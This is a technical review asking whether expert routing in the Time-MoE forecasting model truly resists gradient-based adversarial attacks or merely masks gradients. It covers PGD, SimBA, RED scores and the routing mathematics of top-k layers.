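# Mixture-of-experts routing and resistance to gradient attacks: real robustness or gradient masking

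## Background: expert routing, adversarial attacks and gradient masking

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) neural network, some layers consist of several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each input. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one input. The review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this design as the main way production systems separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it.

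An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a model's input to spoil its output. The standard attacks calculate that change from the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error changes with each number in the input. Expert routing may interfere with these attacks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* that Time-MoE, a forecasting model with expert routing, withstood the standard gradient attack but lost more accuracy to an attack that only submits inputs and reads the outputs. Such a model may really be hard to mislead, or its gradient may be a poor guide to the inputs that would mislead it, which is known as gradient masking. The router may also give an attacker an additional target.

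### The mixture-of-experts layer

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented as a vector. In a dense model, which has no routing, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in a given layer. An MoE layer replaces that block with $n$ experts $E_1, \ldots, E_n$, usually feed-forward networks of identical shape, each with its own parameters. The idea of combining experts goes back to the early 1990s. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (*Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, 2017) turned it into a sparse layer that fits inside a larger network and has up to thousands of experts.

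The router in most open-weight language models is a single linear map, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) notes. It multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a trainable matrix and so produces one score $s_i(x)$ for each expert. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(s_i(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(s_j(x))}.$$

Under top-k routing the layer keeps only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Writing $T_k(x)$ for that set, the output of the sparse layer is

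$$y = \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x),$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gate weight, the number by which the router multiplies the output of a chosen expert. The other experts add nothing to the sum, and the computer never evaluates them. This is the form that *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives for current language models. There are variants: according to *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), some routers use a sigmoid function instead of the softmax, and some rescale the selected weights so that they add up to 1. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, write down a still simpler version with $k = 1$ and no gate weight, in which the layer's output is just the output of the top expert.

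The smooth version of the layer runs every expert and weights each one by its router probability:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

This saves no computation, but it is much easier to analyse, and Puigcerver and colleagues use it for their theoretical results. To compare the smooth and sparse layers, suppose that three experts receive the scores 2.0, 1.9 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. If a slight change to the input swaps the first two scores, the smooth layer moves about 0.05 of the total weight from the first expert to the second, and its output shifts a little. A sparse layer with $k = 1$ drops the first expert and runs the second, so its output jumps if those two experts compute different things.

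The routing boundary of a sparse MoE layer is the set of inputs at which the choice of experts changes, and the layer is generally discontinuous there. Away from the boundary, the choice stays fixed and the layer has an ordinary gradient, which runs through the chosen experts and through their gate weights back into the router. That gradient contains no information about what the unchosen experts would have computed. Shazeer and colleagues noted the "theoretically scary discontinuities" of top-k selection but had not seen them cause trouble in practice. Their observation was about training, where no one searches for the worst nearby input.

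Large models use sparse routing because it lets them add experts with little extra computation. Shazeer and colleagues trained a series of language models that all used about 8 million multiply-and-add operations per word and ran four experts at a time, while the total number of experts rose from 4 to 4,096. The model with only four experts did about as well as ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation. The largest model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 24% lower. During training, the router tended to send inputs to the same few experts, which then learned faster and received even more inputs. To counter this, they added random noise to the router's scores and extra loss terms that encouraged an even spread.

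The same trade holds at today's scale. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model with 36 billion parameters that activates 4 billion of them per token scores within a few points of a dense 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark in the comparison. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card lists 104 billion activated parameters and 16 selected experts out of 896. Any effect of routing on robustness would therefore apply to some very widely used systems.

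### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model go wrong. In the usual setting it must also lie close to a natural input. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, fixes how close: it is the largest change that the attacker may make. For a model $f$, an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$, and a loss function $L$ that measures error, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

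$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

The double bars denote a measure of size, most commonly the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which no single number in the input may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Limits vary by domain. For forecasting models, Zhang and colleagues cap both the size of each change and the share of time points the attacker may change. They measure the damage as the increase in forecast error, since a forecast has no class label.

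*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how tiny changes to an input can do much harm, using only a linear model. Such a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$. If the attacker moves every input number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs with average absolute weight $m$. The effect on the output therefore grows with $n$ while the change to each input stays at $\varepsilon$, and an image has many pixels. The paper's best-known demonstration changed an image classifier's answer with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

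### FGSM and PGD

The linear argument leads directly to an attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as if it were linear around $x$ and takes one step as large as the budget allows:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier this is the worst possible change. A deep network's loss is curved, and the gradient at $x$ can point the wrong way by the time the attacker has moved a distance $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack:

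$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the projection clips each pixel's change from its original value to at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction.

Three settings determine how thoroughly PGD searches. The first is the step size. Steps that are too long overshoot, and steps that are too short may never reach the edge of the budget. Puigcerver and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the edge only if every step pushes it the same way. *MemLoss* (2025) uses larger steps relative to the budget, evaluating image classifiers with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 0.01$, 40 steps and 5 restarts. The 40 steps total almost 13 times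 the budget, so a pixel can change direction and still reach the edge.

An attack should run for enough steps that more would not help. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not improve. They say attacks on common image benchmarks usually need under 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that took a million.

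Random restarts repeat the attack from different random points inside the budget and keep the most harmful result, so that one bad starting point does not decide the outcome. They can reduce robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, more than extra steps do. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps without restarts lowered one image classifier's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%, though on a subset of 1,000 test images.

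Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that there might be isolated inputs with much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. Their networks were dense image classifiers, so the experiments did not test what happens when an attack step moves the input across a routing boundary.

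### What the attacker knows

White-box attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, use the model's parameters and gradients. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees only the model's outputs, sometimes with numerical scores and sometimes just the final answer. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the harmful input on one model and uses it against another, which often works because different models tend to fail on the same inputs.

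The last two can overlap. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker queries the target to label some data, trains a substitute model on those labels, and computes the attack on the substitute without using the target's gradient.

### Gradient masking

The same 2016 paper used the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Harmful inputs still exist within the budget, but the model's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the model or its preprocessing involves randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost zero or grow extremely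 large as they pass back through a very deep computation.

A gradient can be well defined and of normal size and still be useless to an attacker. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an image classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs so that the model learns to withstand them. The training attack took only a single step. A network can do well in such training either by becoming robust or by learning a loss surface on which one-step attacks are weak, and this network had done the second. Its loss curved sharply around each input, and its average gradient was larger than that of an ordinary classifier (0.17 against 0.10). One-step attacks computed on the network itself (white-box attacks) caused errors on 26.6% of test images, whereas attacks transferred from an undefended model caused errors on up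 to 36.3%. Taking a small random step out of the curved region before computing the gradient made the white-box attack much stronger.

Cases like this show why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. It shows only that one search, with one set of settings, found no harmful input, whereas anyone can check the input that a successful attack produces. The loss that an attack reaches is a lower bound on the maximum above, the worst loss within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none does. Carlini and colleagues therefore give little weight to any evaluation without adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defence or architecture.

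Comparing a white-box attack with a query attack can help reveal gradient masking. A white-box attacker knows everything a query attacker knows and more, so they could ignore the gradients and run the query attack on a private copy of the model. On the same model and with the same budget, the best white-box attack must therefore do at least as much damage as the best query attack. If a query attack beats PGD, then PGD has missed harmful inputs, and Carlini and colleagues regard this result as strong evidence of gradient masking.

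A query attack that succeeds where a gradient attack fails suggests gradient masking but doesn't prove it. PGD with too few steps or a badly chosen step size can do worse than a query attack even when the model's gradients are fine. A model that doesn't show this sign may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the usual list of symptoms misses some cases of masking. When the sign does appear, Carlini and colleagues advise examining the individual inputs on which only the query attack succeeded to work out why the gradient attack missed them.

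## The Time-MoE experiment and its possible explanations

Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on data from many fields so that they can forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. Someone who tampered with the recent readings given to such a model, for instance by intercepting them in transit, might steer its forecasts. On Time-MoE, a query attack did more damage than PGD, which is the warning sign that Carlini and colleagues describe. The scores come from the first version of the paper, dated May 2025. That version doesn't link to any code, so its formulas and settings are the main guide to what the attacks did.

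### The six models

The models are TimesFM, Time-MoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, and only Time-MoE uses expert routing. Shi and colleagues presented Time-MoE at the ICLR conference in 2025. Like most language models, it is a decoder-only transformer. It builds a forecast piece by piece, using its earlier output as input. Zhang and colleagues used the base version, which has 50 million parameters.

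Abraha and Lucet (2026) report in *RPATH* that a Time-MoE model of this size has 12 layers with eight experts each. Each layer has its own router and experts, which share no parameters with those of other layers. For each token, the router picks the two experts with the highest scores and applies a softmax to those two scores to get the gate weights. Time-MoE treats each time point as a token, whereas some forecasting models use patches of neighbouring points. An input of 128 points therefore involves 128 × 12 = 1,536 separate choices of two experts.

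### The attacks and their budget

Each model saw 128 past values and, for most series, forecast the next 48. The data came from eight datasets in GIFT-Eval, a forecasting benchmark, and covered energy, road traffic, cloud computing, weather, sales and births. Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker in two ways:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \le rL, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{var}(x).$$

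The first condition limits the number of changed points to a fraction $r$ of the input length $L$. The second limits the change at any one point to $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the input. Both $r$ and $\varepsilon$ took the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the main scores are averages over all 16 combinations. When $r$ was below 1, the attack changed the most recent points because the forecasts were most sensitive to them.

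An attacker does not know the future, so the untargeted attack pushes the forecast away from the one the model makes from the unaltered input, called the clean forecast. The targeted attacks pull the forecast towards an altered version of the clean forecast, such as its mirror image, or the same curve at half the height or with a steady drift.

PGD ran for 300 steps of size 0.05. It could be used on only four models, because Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert their inputs into discrete categories, which leaves no usable gradient.

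Zhang and colleagues also ran two query attacks. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient one input value at a time by changing that value slightly and measuring how the loss changes. A full estimate over 128 points takes at least 129 queries, so ZOO's limit of 500 queries allowed at most three full estimates, while PGD used 300 exact gradients. ZOO was the weakest attack overall, which is unsurprising with so few queries.

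The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA) does not estimate gradients. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, takes a step along it and keeps the change if the loss improves. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that also fails, it leaves the input unchanged. The directions can be single time points, smooth waves or wavelets, which are short patterns at several time scales. Wavelets did the most damage, and the main scores appear to use them.

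### Relative Error Deviation

Zhang and colleagues measured damage with a score of their own, the Relative Error Deviation (RED). For an untargeted attack it is

$$\text{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{adv}} - E_{\text{raw}}}{E_{\text{raw}}},$$

where $E_{\text{raw}}$ is the forecast error on the clean input and $E_{\text{adv}}$ the error on the attacked one. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) The error is the sum of the absolute misses divided by the sum of the absolute true values. On the Solar dataset, for example, Time-MoE has a clean error of 0.41. A RED of 0.65 corresponds to an attacked error of about 0.41 × 1.65 = 0.68, and a RED of 1.43 to about 1.00.

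A targeted attack succeeds by reducing the forecast's distance to the target, so the numerator becomes $E_{\text{raw}} - E_{\text{adv}}$, with both errors measured from the target. A score of 1 means the attacked forecast matches the target exactly, 0 means it is as far from the target as the clean forecast, and a negative score means it is farther away.

In the untargeted case, the paper's pseudocode is inconsistent with its published scores. The pseudocode measures the errors of both the clean and attacked forecasts from the clean forecast, which would make every score enormous because the clean forecast's error would be zero. The published scores make sense only if the errors are measured from the true future values. A score of −0.01 for UniTS on one dataset supports this reading, because a score measured from the clean forecast could not be negative. The attack therefore maximised a different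 quantity from the one the score reports.

### Untargeted results

The table gives the untargeted scores for the four models that faced both attacks. The averages are simple means over the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Time-MoE, PGD | Time-MoE, SimBA | UniTS, PGD | UniTS, SimBA | Moirai, PGD | Moirai, SimBA | TimesFM, PGD | TimesFM, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle (traffic) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.44 | 27.45 | 0.96 |
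| BizITObs-L2C (cloud) | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 14.59 | 1.47 |
| Electricity | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 27.25 | 1.45 |
| ETT1 (energy) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 32.45 | 1.66 |
| Hierarchical Sales | 0.08 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 0.23 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 45.28 | 3.99 |
| Jena Weather | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 38.32 | 2.19 |
| Solar | 0.65 | 1.43 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 48.79 | 3.03 |
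| US Births | 0.81 | 1.60 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 30.28 | 3.16 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 33.05 | 2.24 |

SimBA did more damage to Time-MoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, by a factor ranging from 1.6 on Loop Seattle to about 10 on Jena Weather. PGD did more damage to the other three models, except for Moirai on BizITObs-L2C, where SimBA did slightly more (0.39 against 0.35). Averaged over the datasets, PGD raised Time-MoE's error the least of the four models, while SimBA raised only TimesFM's error more than Time-MoE's.

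Comparing the two attacks on Time-MoE is more reliable than ranking the models. Time-MoE's two scores have the same clean error as their denominator, but the ranked models have different clean errors, and Zhang and colleagues warn that RED exaggerates the damage to a model with a very low clean error. Time-MoE's lead over UniTS under PGD also depends on one dataset, Hierarchical Sales. Without it, both models average about 0.33.

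A white-box attacker can choose whichever attack works better. Taking the more harmful of the two attacks for each model and dataset gives averages of 0.47 for UniTS, 0.77 for Time-MoE, 0.92 for Moirai and 33 for TimesFM. By this measure, Time-MoE looks unremarkable. Its low PGD score understated the possible damage by a factor of at least 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome. Time-MoE's scores were identical to two decimal places. This adds no evidence, because Time-MoE predicts a single value for each time point, and the score for such a forecast is just its absolute error.

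### Targeted results

The targeted attacks gave the same ordering for Time-MoE. UniTS is a useful comparison. The last four rows of the table cover targets that shift only part of the clean forecast.

| Target | Time-MoE, PGD | Time-MoE, SimBA | UniTS, PGD | UniTS, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 0.225 | 0.416 | 0.447 | 0.137 |
| Half the height | −0.131 | 0.599 | −0.757 | −0.397 |
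| Twice the height | −0.021 | 0.379 | −0.007 | −0.398 |
| Drift, strength 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.538 | −0.172 | −0.100 |
| Drift, strength 0.1 | 0.124 | 0.460 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| Last quarter shifted | −3.755 | −0.899 | −6.162 | −5.066 |
| First quarter shifted | −3.847 | −0.942 | −5.984 | −4.611 |
| Second half shifted | −1.537 | −0.193 | −2.610 | −2.260 |
| First half shifted | −1.699 | −0.041 | −2.511 | −2.044 |

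When the attack's target is half the clean forecast, the distance between the two equals the size of the target, so $E_{\text{raw}}$ is exactly 1. SimBA's score of 0.599 means that it reduced this distance to about 0.40 times the target's size, while PGD increased it to about 1.13 times.

An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, which scores 0. A negative score therefore shows that the search failed by the measure used, and is not evidence that the model is hard to steer. For halving, SimBA found inputs that PGD missed, even though PGD had full access to the model.

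### The explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer

Zhang and colleagues devote only a few sentences to Time-MoE. They attribute its resistance to PGD to the router, "likely due to its MoE gating mechanism disrupting gradient flow", and add that the model remains vulnerable to black-box attacks. Later they write that the router "may disrupt gradient flow". They are right to hedge, because they never tested the model with the router altered or removed, and they report no measurements of its gradients that would test the idea.

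The explanation also fits poorly with how the paper frames it. It appears under a heading about designs that may offer "implicit robustness", and the abstract lists structural sparsity (using only part of the model for each input) among the features that may improve robustness. But if the router merely disrupts the gradient, the harmful inputs still exist, and SimBA found some of them. For support, Zhang and colleagues cite Puigcerver and colleagues, who make the different claim that mixtures of experts can really be more robust.

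In December 2025 Zhang and colleagues revised the paper and dropped structural sparsity from the abstract. This makes sparsity less prominent but does not retract the claim about Time-MoE. The new abstract reports that attacks built on one forecasting model transfer only weakly to another, and that fine-tuning on attacked inputs makes the models considerably more robust, even when those inputs come from other domains. Weak transfer makes transfer attacks, a common check for gradient masking, less useful here. If attacks seldom carry over between any two forecasting models, a transfer attack's failure against Time-MoE is little evidence about its router. The abstract of Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Toward Generalizable and Trustworthy Foundation Models for Time-Series Analysis* (2026), also stresses defences that transfer and does not mention mixtures of experts.

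### Could the attack itself be at fault?

PGD may have done badly for reasons unrelated to routing. One candidate is its starting point. The untargeted attack maximises the distance between the attacked forecast and the clean one. With a squared loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 = 2\,J^\top \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the forecast with respect to the input. At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, and so is the gradient. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which is then zero too, so it would never move from the unaltered input.

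The usual remedy is a random start, which Zhang and colleagues don't mention. PGD must have moved from its starting point at least some of the time, since it raised TimesFM's error 33-fold. They may have used a random start without saying so, or rounding differences between two runs of a model could have produced a tiny gradient, which the sign function would turn into a full step. If PGD moved on only some inputs, the measured average damage would be too low, which would be consistent with Time-MoE's near-zero scores on Jena Weather and Hierarchical Sales. SimBA doesn't have this problem, because it takes a step before checking the loss.

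But a stalled start cannot fully explain PGD's weakness on Time-MoE, because PGD also did worse than SimBA for all nine targets in the targeted attacks. In those attacks the clean forecast differs from the target, so the loss is not at its minimum and the gradient at the unaltered input is generally not zero.

The step size is another possible cause. The budget scales with the variance of the input, but Zhang and colleagues give one fixed step of 0.05. If they first rescaled every series to a variance of 1, then 300 steps cover a distance of 15, which is more than enough for the largest budget of 1. On unscaled data, the step could be too small or too large. A series with a standard deviation of 100 has a variance of 10,000, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would let each point change by 5,000, but PGD could move it by at most 15. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same $\varepsilon$ would allow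 a change of only 0.005. Each step would then be ten times the budget, and after projection the points would jump between the two edges of the allowed range.

A budget of 5,000 for a series that typically varies by 100 would be absurd, so Zhang and colleagues probably did rescale the data, or used the standard deviation where they write "variance". The settings also worked well against TimesFM, but they could still have suited Time-MoE badly if its loss changes direction over shorter distances than TimesFM's. Smaller steps would then help the attack, and the result would partly reflect a poor choice of settings.

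PGD also seems to have returned the last point it reached instead of the best one it found. Zhang and colleagues report that, past a certain budget, targeted attacks stopped improving and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to "oversteering". Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so a search that kept its best point should not normally do worse as the budget grows. This flaw would hurt PGD more than SimBA, which accepts a step only if it improves the loss.

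It is also unclear whether SimBA kept to the same budget. The pseudocode gives every attack the same limits, but the printed formula for SimBA, unlike the one for PGD, contains no projection back into the budget. Wavelet steps overlap in time, so several can add up at a single point and exceed the cap. If that happened, SimBA had an unfair advantage, and the comparison would no longer be evidence of masking. However, SimBA would have had this advantage against every model, and it still did much less damage than PGD to UniTS and TimesFM.

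### What UniTS reveals about the scores

The UniTS results complicate any explanation that depends on routing. UniTS has no router, yet SimBA scored higher than PGD for six of its nine targets, and PGD pushed UniTS's forecasts away from the target in seven of the nine cases. Time-MoE is therefore not the only model with poor targeted results under PGD. For TimesFM and Moirai, PGD did better than SimBA on all nine targets.

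SimBA's negative scores are more puzzling. It keeps only steps that improve its objective, so it should never finish farther from the target than it began, but for UniTS it did on seven of the nine targets. The most likely reason is that the attack improved one measure of error while the score was calculated with another. Zhang and colleagues list both squared and absolute error as possible losses for the attack, and the score uses absolute error.

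A small example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose the target equals the clean forecast at three time points and is 1 unit higher at the fourth. The clean forecast's total squared error and total absolute error are then both 1. If the attack produces a forecast that misses the target by 0.4 at all four points, the squared error drops to 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, which is an improvement under the attack's objective. But the absolute error rises to 1.6, so RED is −0.6.

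This effect can explain mildly negative scores but not the worst ones. With an equal shift over a quarter of the forecast, the absolute error can at most double while the squared error drops, so RED cannot fall below −1. Time-MoE's SimBA scores for those targets, −0.899 and −0.942, are within this limit. The scores for UniTS are around −5, so something else must differ there between what the attack optimised and what the score measured, perhaps how the code scaled the series or grouped them when deciding whether to keep a step.

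The targeted scores are therefore rougher evidence than their three decimals suggest, but for Time-MoE they agree in direction with the untargeted scores. SimBA scored higher than PGD in all 17 Time-MoE comparisons, eight untargeted and nine targeted, which was not true of any other model. A mismatch between the loss and the score would not by itself favour SimBA, since both attacks used the same objective.

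### How stable Time-MoE's routing is

If the router misled PGD by switching experts as the input changed, the attack must have crossed routing boundaries. Abraha and Lucet provide some evidence on how easily that happens, although they were trying to explain routing decisions and ran no adversarial attacks. They took 100 inputs of 96 time points each, selected three heavily weighted experts per input, and altered the stretches of the series that most affected each expert's gate weight. They then checked whether the router still chose the same pair of experts.

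Gentle alterations, such as smoothing a stretch or replacing it with its mean, changed the pair in 1 of 300 cases. Aggressive ones, such as setting the stretch to zero, adding strong noise or reversing its trend, changed it in 299. Abraha and Lucet conclude that the router responds only to alterations that destroy important structure, not to superficial ones.

Other figures in the same paper make this contrast less clear. In a separate run with only gentle alterations, the pair changed in 4.3% of cases. Overall, the pair changed in 79% of all 300 cases, which is hard to reconcile with 299 successes for the aggressive alterations alone.

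Abraha and Lucet also added random noise to the whole input, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and found the routing unchanged in 96.8% of trials. They counted a layer as unchanged if the set of experts used anywhere in the series stayed the same. This test is lenient because a layer picks two of only eight experts at each of 96 time points, so many of those points can switch experts without changing the overall set.

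The data may also have been scaled incorrectly. On the Weather dataset, where routing was perfectly stable, the mean squared error of the forecasts was about 974,000, which gives a root mean squared error of about 987. The Weather series that Abraha and Lucet plot has values near 990, so the errors were about as large as the values. Either the forecasts and the true values were on different scales, or the model received data without the rescaling it needs. If the data was not rescaled, noise of 0.1 on values near 990 was too small to test anything.

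These experiments don't show how routing behaves under PGD. If Zhang and colleagues standardised their series, their smallest budget let the attacker change a quarter of the points by up to 0.25 each, and the largest let every point change by up to 1. Both limits exceed the standard deviation of the strongest noise in the stability test. PGD also chooses the direction of each change, whereas the noise was random. The attack may therefore have crossed many routing boundaries even though the noise crossed few. Neither study counted how often the chosen experts changed during an attack.

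Abraha and Lucet did find that routing is especially sensitive in one place, the last layer. When they added small amounts of noise to the model's internal vectors at the first, fifth or ninth layer, the gate weights in the last layer changed 2.2 to 2.6 times as much as those in other layers.

The effect of routing boundaries on PGD also depends on how much the forecast jumps when experts switch. Abraha and Lucet report that experts in different layers tend to depend on the same stretches of the input, with an average overlap of 0.677 out of 1, and they interpret this as redundancy. If the experts within a layer were redundant, switching between them would barely change the forecast, and routing boundaries would do little to confuse PGD. But the overlap only concerns which parts of the input affect the routers' choices, not whether two experts in the same layer would produce similar outputs.

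### The missing matched control

Even if PGD ran perfectly, the experiment could not isolate the effect of routing, because Time-MoE differs from the other models in several ways. Of the four models attacked with PGD, it is the only one with a router, the only one that reads time points individually instead of in patches, and the only one whose developers trained it with a Huber loss, which penalises large errors less steeply than a squared loss does. Any of these differences could change how the loss responds to small changes in the input.

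Time-MoE feeds its own outputs back in as it forecasts, which lengthens the path that a gradient must travel. This seems less likely to explain its resistance, because TimesFM does the same and PGD did more damage to it than to any other model. Size may also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, although the version of TimesFM with 200 million parameters was more vulnerable than the one with 500 million.

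A proper control would be a dense version of Time-MoE that reads single time points and has the same training data and loss. If PGD were more effective than SimBA on the dense model but less effective on the sparse one, with identical settings, routing would be the obvious cause. If SimBA were more effective on both, something other than routing would have to explain it.

Two existing models that could be compared are Moirai and its mixture-of-experts relative, Moirai-MoE. Zhang and colleagues have already tested Moirai, and PGD did more damage on seven of the eight datasets. Running the same attacks on Moirai-MoE would show whether the order reverses.

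However, the result might not carry over to Time-MoE, because the two models select experts differently. Time-MoE's routers compute learned scores, while Moirai-MoE compares each token with a learned reference point for each expert and selects the closest matches. Abraha and Lucet tested a Moirai-MoE model with six layers and 32 experts per layer. Even slight alterations changed its routing on every input, although they changed only about 20% of the individual selections. An attack on Moirai-MoE would therefore probably cross routing boundaries far more often than the same attack on Time-MoE.

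## First view: the router hides the gradient

On this view, harmful inputs exist close to Time-MoE's clean inputs, but the router prevents PGD from finding them. Differentiating a top-k layer shows that an exact gradient does reach the input, although Zhang and colleagues describe the router as disrupting "gradient flow", which suggests otherwise. The gradient contains no information about the experts that the router did not choose. The view is most convincing as a claim that the gradient is accurate for tiny changes to the input but can be badly wrong for larger changes that the budget also allows.

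### The input gradient of a top-k layer

To differentiate the layer, it helps to write the selection as a separate factor. Let $m_i(x)$ be 1 if the router chooses expert $i$ and 0 if it does not, so that the output is $y = \sum_i m_i g_i E_i$. The product rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \underbrace{\sum_i m_i\, g_i \frac{\partial E_i}{\partial x}}_{\text{experts}} + \underbrace{\sum_i m_i\, E_i \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial x}}_{\text{gate weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g_i\, E_i \frac{\partial m_i}{\partial x}}_{\text{selection}}.$$

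The expert term describes how the chosen experts' outputs respond to the input, and the gate-weight term describes how the router shifts weight among those experts. The selection term should capture changes in which experts are chosen, but $m_i$ is constant except at a routing boundary, where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined on the boundary. *DenseMixer*, a paper on fine-tuning MoE models, makes the same expansion for the router's parameters and notes that conventional training sets the selection term to zero.

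The gate-weight term has a simple form. If the router scores each expert by $s_i = w_i^\top x$ and uses the softmax probability $p_i$ as the gate weight, then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i \Big(w_i - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big)^{\!\top}.$$

The sum over $j$ includes the unchosen experts, so their scores affect the gradient, but their outputs do not. Time-MoE applies the softmax only to the two chosen scores, and its gate-weight term works out as

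$$g_1 g_2\,(E_1 - E_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top.$$

This compares the two chosen experts and contains nothing about the other six. It is generally not zero, so Time-MoE's routers do pass a gradient back. Shazeer and colleagues noted in 2017 that gradients pass through the router to its inputs.

At a boundary, the router replaces a chosen expert $a$ with an unchosen expert $b$. Their scores are equal at that point, so they would receive the same gate weight $g$, and the layer's output jumps by $g(E_b - E_a)$. In Time-MoE, $a$ is the lower-ranked of two experts whose weights add up to 1, so $g$ is at most a half.

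In a smooth layer, which runs every expert, the gradient reflects how much the experts disagree. Puigcerver and colleagues show that when two experts have equal weight, the router's contribution to the gradient of a smooth two-expert layer is $\tfrac14 (f_1 - f_2)(s_1 - s_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their router vectors. In a sparse layer with $k = 1$, the output jumps at this point instead, and the gradient on either side does not show the jump.

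*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry of these jumps. The boundaries divide the layer's input space into regions, each with its own set of experts. Because the boundaries have zero volume, an attack step almost never lands exactly on one, but it can easily cross one. With a linear router, the distance from an input to the boundary between experts $a$ and $b$ is the difference between their scores divided by the length of $w_a - w_b$.

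They also calculate how soon a random walk leaves its region. If the walk's typical spread in each direction equals the distance to the nearest boundary, the probability that it has crossed a boundary is at least 32%. If the spread is half that distance, this minimum drops to about 5%. But PGD does not move at random, so it can cross a boundary sooner than a random walk, or move away from it and never cross.

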